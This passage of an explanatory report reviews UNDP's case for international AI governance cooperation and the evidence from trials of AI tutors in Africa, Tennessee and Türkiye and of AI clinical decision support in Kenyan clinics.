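Open models offer a compromise, because local developers can download and adapt them and the supplier cannot easily take them back. UNDP supports them cautiously, since they may be more vulnerable to misuse and cyberattacks, and their makers may tie them to paid services. Their quality also varies. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that the gap between understanding and usable advice averaged 30 percent for open-weight models and 17 percent for proprietary ones. Yet Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did better than any proprietary model at avoiding advice that could get users punished by their families, employers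 or communities.

Open access to data also raises the question of who owns it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, uses an app to collect recordings from Māori speakers and trains AI on them for chatbots and language learning. UNDP presents this as a way to develop AI that respects Indigenous peoples' data, which technology companies often use without consent or payment.

### Where countries need each other

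Few countries can shape the direction of AI alone. According to UNDP, about $70 billion of the roughly $97 billion in notable AI investment in 2024 went to the United States. *AI for Development*, by UNDP's chief digital officer, Robert Opp, says that Africa has 2 percent of the world's data centres and that only 5 percent of its AI innovators have the computing power they need. Researchers in low HDI countries have increased their international collaboration on AI faster than researchers elsewhere, but from such a low base that the absolute gap with very high HDI countries has grown.

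UNDP's case for cooperation draws on a 2024 analysis of nine areas of AI policy. The analysis considers four reasons for governments to coordinate:

- **Cross-border externalities.** One country's AI can harm or benefit people in another.
- **Regulatory arbitrage.** Companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest.
- **Uneven governance.** Some governments are much less able than others to regulate AI themselves.
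- **Interoperability.** Some rules and technical systems work only if they are compatible across borders.

| Policy area | Reasons rated high | Reasons rated mixed | Reasons rated low | Overall case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of computing providers | All four | None | None | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Externalities, arbitrage, interoperability | Uneven governance | None | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Externalities, uneven governance, interoperability | Arbitrage | None | Strong |
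| Risk management protocols | Externalities, arbitrage, uneven governance | Interoperability | None | Strong |
| Content provenance | Uneven governance, interoperability | Externalities, arbitrage | None | Strong |
| Data provenance | Externalities, arbitrage | Interoperability | Uneven governance | Mixed |
| Chip distribution | Uneven governance | Externalities, arbitrage | Interoperability | Mixed |
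| Data privacy | None | Externalities | Arbitrage, uneven governance, interoperability | Weak |
| Bias mitigation | None | Uneven governance | Externalities, arbitrage, interoperability | Weak |

The case for international cooperation is strongest for oversight of computing providers. Companies that rent out computing power are well placed to notice when a customer trains a very large model, but if only one country makes them report it, the customer can rent elsewhere. Content provenance records, which show where an image or text came from, help only if platforms in other countries can read them. By contrast, a government can do a good deal about privacy with its own laws. Companies have even applied the EU's privacy law abroad without a treaty, because they found it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere.

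The ratings show where coordination would be useful but not whether governments will agree to it. The distribution of chips gets only a mixed score, although a shortage of computing power is among the main complaints of poorer countries.

UNDP places its hopes in the Global Digital Compact, in which 193 countries promised in September 2024 to hold a continuing, science-informed dialogue on AI regulation. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for this purpose: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue gives every member state a chance to speak. That is valuable for countries outside the G7 and the OECD, which did much of the earlier work on common principles. But neither body can inspect a model or give orders to a company, so they are poorly suited to the areas where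 the case for coordination is strongest.

The United States and China have more control over those areas. Axios reported that the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. This matches one of UNDP's priorities and suggests that rivals can cooperate when both fear the same accident. There is less evidence of progress beyond that. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Oversight of computing providers is much less likely than an incident channel because it would require each government to reveal more about its own industry. Other countries are not part of these talks, although they would bear some of the consequences of an accident.

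Funding for AI in poorer countries is another weak point. The Compact only asked the UN Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing. UNDP and Italy's G7 presidency designed an AI Hub for Sustainable Development to support African economies, but it cannot replace a steady budget for computing power and data.

The World Bank's "adopt, adapt, advance" framework helps governments decide how to spend limited funds. Adopting means using existing tools, adapting means fitting them to local conditions, and advancing means building leading models and the infrastructure behind them. Each step costs more than the last, and the Bank expects adapting to bring the largest benefits. It also notes that because a few companies have already spent billions on the leading models, other countries can customise them without paying that cost again, an advantage of concentration that UNDP mostly overlooks.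 Countries risk depending on one supplier, so the Bank advises governments to make sure their systems work with several.

Cooperation among poorer countries also looks most feasible in adapting AI. UNDP suggests they pool infrastructure and expertise and take common positions in negotiations. Countries that share a language could, for example, fund one dataset and one set of tests, then buy AI services together. This would give them more influence over suppliers than any has alone, and it would not require the consent of the United States or China.

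## Using AI in education and health care

UNDP's third area for action, "capabilities that count", is about schools and health services. It starts from a distinction between basic capabilities, such as surviving infancy and attending school, and enhanced ones. Enhanced capabilities depend on quality, such as what pupils learn and how good health care is.

Countries have made most of their progress in basic health and education. Life expectancy worldwide has risen by 8.4 years since 1990, and fewer than one in ten children are out of primary school. But only about 40 percent of children reach basic skills in mathematics and science. The share is 67 percent in very high HDI countries and 4 percent in low HDI countries. The gap between countries in infant deaths has narrowed, while the gap in deaths at older ages has grown.

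The Human Development Index counts years of schooling but does not measure how much pupils learn. If an AI tutor doubled children's progress in reading, the country's score could stay the same for years, until those children stayed in school longer or earned more. A government that judged its schools by the index would therefore have little reason to buy such a tutor.

### Teaching methods that already work

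UNDP wants schools to use AI to extend teaching methods backed by good evidence. Its main example is teaching at the right level. In many classrooms, the teacher works through a textbook for 12-year-olds although some pupils cannot yet read a paragraph. Under this method, teachers find out what each pupil can do, group pupils by level instead of age, and teach each group from its level. UNDP reports that this kind of teaching, along with structured lesson plans, brings benefits worth 65 times its cost in low- and middle-income countries.

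The method needs a lot of staff time, so AI might help. A chatbot can adjust its questions to each pupil without another teacher. But trials in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda found that tutoring by phone call, a cheap alternative, can also teach many pupils at the right level.

UNDP also wants schools to teach critical thinking (judging information), creative thinking (producing and improving ideas) and relational thinking (taking account of other people and of nature). It reports that 15-year-olds who are weak critical thinkers are over three times as likely as strong ones to trust or distrust everything they read online. But UNDP inferred critical thinking from scores in mathematics, reading and science, so this is a finding about school achievement. The main trials of AI tutors have also tested school subjects, and they provide little evidence on creativity or empathy.

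### What AI tutors have achieved

UNDP considers AI tutoring proven in Ghana and Nigeria. Trials there measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation would move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile.

In Ghana, pupils in eleven schools spent an hour a week practising mathematics with Rori, a tutor they messaged on WhatsApp. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that their scores grew by about 0.36 standard deviations more than other pupils' scores. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes plans for a larger trial, with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils, to test whether the gain holds in ordinary conditions.

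The Nigerian trial took place in nine public schools in Benin City in mid-2024. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, held a lottery among first-year senior secondary pupils who volunteered. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and walked around the room to keep them on task. Six weeks later, the winners scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the pupils who lost the lottery. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the regular end-of-year exam. This second result is more convincing because the exam covered a whole year's material.

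De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because pupils normally learn little in a year. Their projection that a full year of sessions would bring a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations is much less reliable, because it assumes that pupils would keep improving at the same rate. The winners also got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English practice, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra practice.

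A trial in Sierra Leone deals with that problem. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 12 schools, where randomly chosen classes used the company's chatbot in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The chatbot did not add to lesson time, and teachers in both groups had the same training. Scores in the classes with AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used it. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49.

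Stronger pupils gained more in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation of earlier attainment. If that pattern is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one standard deviation below average the gain was about 0.06. This is a serious problem for UNDP, because teaching at the right level is meant to help pupils who have fallen behind. By contrast, Andersen, Graffy and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Build a Reader* that a literacy programme in Ghana's low-fee private schools raised scores by 0.5 standard deviations in nine months and helped weaker pupils most.

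### Companion or crutch

UNDP expects little from equipment alone. Giving children laptops to use at home had no notable effect on achievement or cognitive skills in Peru or Costa Rica. UNDP hopes pupils will come to see AI as a "companion" that helps them reach their goals. An experiment at a Turkish high school shows why a tool that feels helpful may not help.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, called unrestricted AI a "crutch". Their trial covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms and ran for four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils who practised mathematics with a standard version of GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but then did 17 percent worse on a test taken without it. Pupils who used a version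 that gave hints and withheld the answer solved 127 percent more practice problems but did no better on the test than pupils who had practised without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

These results suggest a more exact definition:

effect on learning = unaided score after practice with AI − unaided score after practice without AI

An AI tool that acts as a crutch improves pupils' results during practice but lowers their scores on later tests without it, while one that acts as a companion raises those scores. The Turkish tutor with hints did neither, which shows that a tool can avoid harming learning without improving it. Practice results and surveys of how much pupils like the tool cannot distinguish these three cases. A ministry should therefore ask suppliers for results from tests that pupils later take without the AI.

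Pupils can also ignore a well-designed AI tutor. In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the online learning organisation Khan Academy. Khanmigo was available throughout daily remedial mathematics sessions and gave hints rather than answers. Pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as would be expected from Khan Academy's exercises without the AI, based on earlier research. The typical pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

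| Place | How pupils used AI | Difference on later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | An hour a week with a tutor on a phone | +0.36 standard deviations |
| Nigeria | Extra sessions in pairs, guided by a teacher | +0.23 (English) |
| Sierra Leone | Half of mathematics lessons, led by a teacher | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Optional help during remedial sessions | +0.06 to 0.08 a year |
| Türkiye, with hints | Practice sessions in class | None |
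| Türkiye, unrestricted | Practice sessions in class | 17 percent lower |

The tests and pupils differed too much for a strict ranking. Still, in Nigeria and Sierra Leone a teacher made working with the AI the main activity of the lesson, while in Tennessee pupils had to choose to ask for help. Adult supervision may matter more than the AI. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all had access to Khan Academy's ordinary exercises. The project gave schools more help in organising the use of these exercises. Khan Academy, which has an interest in the result, puts the effect at 0.45 standard deviations, larger than that of any AI tutor in the table.

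AI can also support teachers and tutors. Oreopoulos and Low describe a US trial in which a language model gave human tutors suggestions while they taught. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gains were largest for the least experienced tutors. This approach is promising for countries with many undertrained teachers, and it resembles what UNDP proposes for health care.

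### Extending medical expertise

UNDP wants AI to help health workers do work that would otherwise require a specialist. With AI, a community health worker might screen women for breast cancer, or a small clinic might detect signs of leukaemia from ten routine laboratory measurements. Sub-Saharan Africa needs this help because it has only about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the OECD average.

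Patients need good care as well as access to a clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Many of these patients needed better care, which is what UNDP means by an enhanced capability.

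UNDP's safeguards begin with validation, meaning that a clinic should have evidence that a tool works on patients like its own. A medical device can work well on average but fail some groups. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, give readings that are too high for nonwhite patients. Bias audits test for such differences. Suppose a screening tool misses 5 percent of cancers in cities and 20 percent in villages, and four fifths of the cancers are in cities. The overall miss rate is 8 percent, which looks acceptable unless someone checks the two groups separately.

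Health services should also tell patients when they use AI, and keep monitoring it after they introduce it. Telling patients gives them a real choice only if they can go elsewhere, and many cannot. Monitoring matters because suppliers change their products. During its nine-week trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model pupils were using with a newer one. If a supplier made a similar change to an approved medical tool, the regulator would have to decide whether the evidence for the earlier version still applied.

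### Better advice does not always mean better care

UNDP cites a randomised trial in which a language model made better diagnoses than physicians, but physicians who could consult it did not do significantly better than those who could not. This result counts against the view that people and AI work best together.

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, tested the idea in ordinary practice. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. Software called AI Consult reads their notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) examined about 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the software made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

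Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether the software improved patients' outcomes. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI group but was also consistent with no effect.

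Expert reviewers judged that the software did improve the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, which left little room for improvement, and the clinics already audited their own work. Detecting a reduction in deaths or hospital stays would be even harder and would probably require more than 100,000 patients. The trial therefore rules out a large short-term benefit in clinics like these, but not a modest one.

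Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert and rated about 92 percent of its recommendations as safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases and partly in 57.3 percent. The reviewers thought the officers' decisions were unjustified in most cases. As with Khanmigo in Tennessee, a better model alone would not solve this problem.

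The software cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. This comparison leaves out the computers and electronic records system the software needs, which Penda already had.

Newer systems give more accurate diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 percent and 47 percent. MAI-DxO performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (Syzov, 2026). The Kenyan trial used the older GPT-4o.

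Syzov also notes that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and Microsoft did not include those specialists or teams in the comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the cases were simulations, so they did not establish whether patients would fare better. The results also apply only where somebody can carry out the tests the system orders. A rural clinic may have no laboratory, and the right diagnosis is of limited use if the pharmacy has no medicine.

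### Where there is no doctor to complement

UNDP wants AI to enhance human contact in health care, not replace it. In a hospital with enough doctors, this means a doctor uses AI but remains responsible for the patient. The principle is harder to apply in a village where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away. If a doctor must approve every diagnosis, the shortage of doctors also limits how many people AI can help.

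A fair test there would compare AI with the care people get now, which may be a drug seller's guess or nothing at all. By that standard, a tool much less accurate than MAI-DxO could do a lot of good. But a confident wrong answer might also persuade someone to stay home who would otherwise have travelled to a hospital.

Using AI to provide diagnostic advice where there is no doctor is defensible, but using it to replace every health worker is not. Somebody still has to examine a child, draw blood, notice that a patient has misunderstood, and arrange transport to a hospital. This could be a nurse or a trained community health worker, provided that the health service stays legally responsible for the tool and sets clear rules for referral. AI should have the most autonomy where mistakes are easy to notice and correct, and the least where a missed diagnosis could kill within hours.

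There is still little evidence for this arrangement. Penda's clinics are urban and well organised, and their clinical officers have years of training. The Penda and Microsoft studies did not test AI with a community health worker working alone. Trials of that kind would be more useful to low HDI countries than another comparison of AI with American physicians.

### Starting conditions

UNDP finds that countries with low HDI scores tend to have pupils with weaker basic skills, less complex exports and governments less ready for AI. These weaknesses reinforce one another. Pupils who read poorly get less from a chatbot, and later from AI at work. A government with few technical staff may struggle to tell a good product from a bad one, and UNDP warns that institutions short of resources are more likely to adopt questionable AI. It also finds that digital tools in schools bring larger gains in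 countries with higher HDI scores.

Training looks like the easiest obstacle to overcome, since teachers had only one day of it in Sierra Leone and three in Nigeria. Equipment and electricity are harder. De Simone and colleagues chose their nine schools for their computer labs, but power cuts and internet failures still interrupted the sessions. Pupils in both countries shared devices in pairs, which halves the number a school must buy but doesn't help schools without power. Health tools like AI Consult also need clinics that keep electronic records.

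Developing local data and regulation takes even longer. In the Philippines, for example, UNDP says a lack of local data, expertise, funding and oversight holds back the use of language models in eye care. UNDP's safeguards would require a regulator to check evidence, commission audits and monitor products through each update. Many low-HDI countries cannot do this for every tool. They could begin with a short list of approved products and rely partly on trials in neighbouring countries with similar patients.

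UNDP tells low- and middle-income countries to avoid "vanity" AI projects, which have little connection to a country's existing industries and expertise. A national chatbot that no school or clinic uses would be one example. A tutoring programme can be another if it supplies tablets without paying for teachers to make pupils use them. Schools with working computer labs and clinics with electronic records are the sensible places to start. Elsewhere, a ministry will usually help more pupils by paying for teaching matched to what they already know or for tutoring by phone call, neither of which requires AI.
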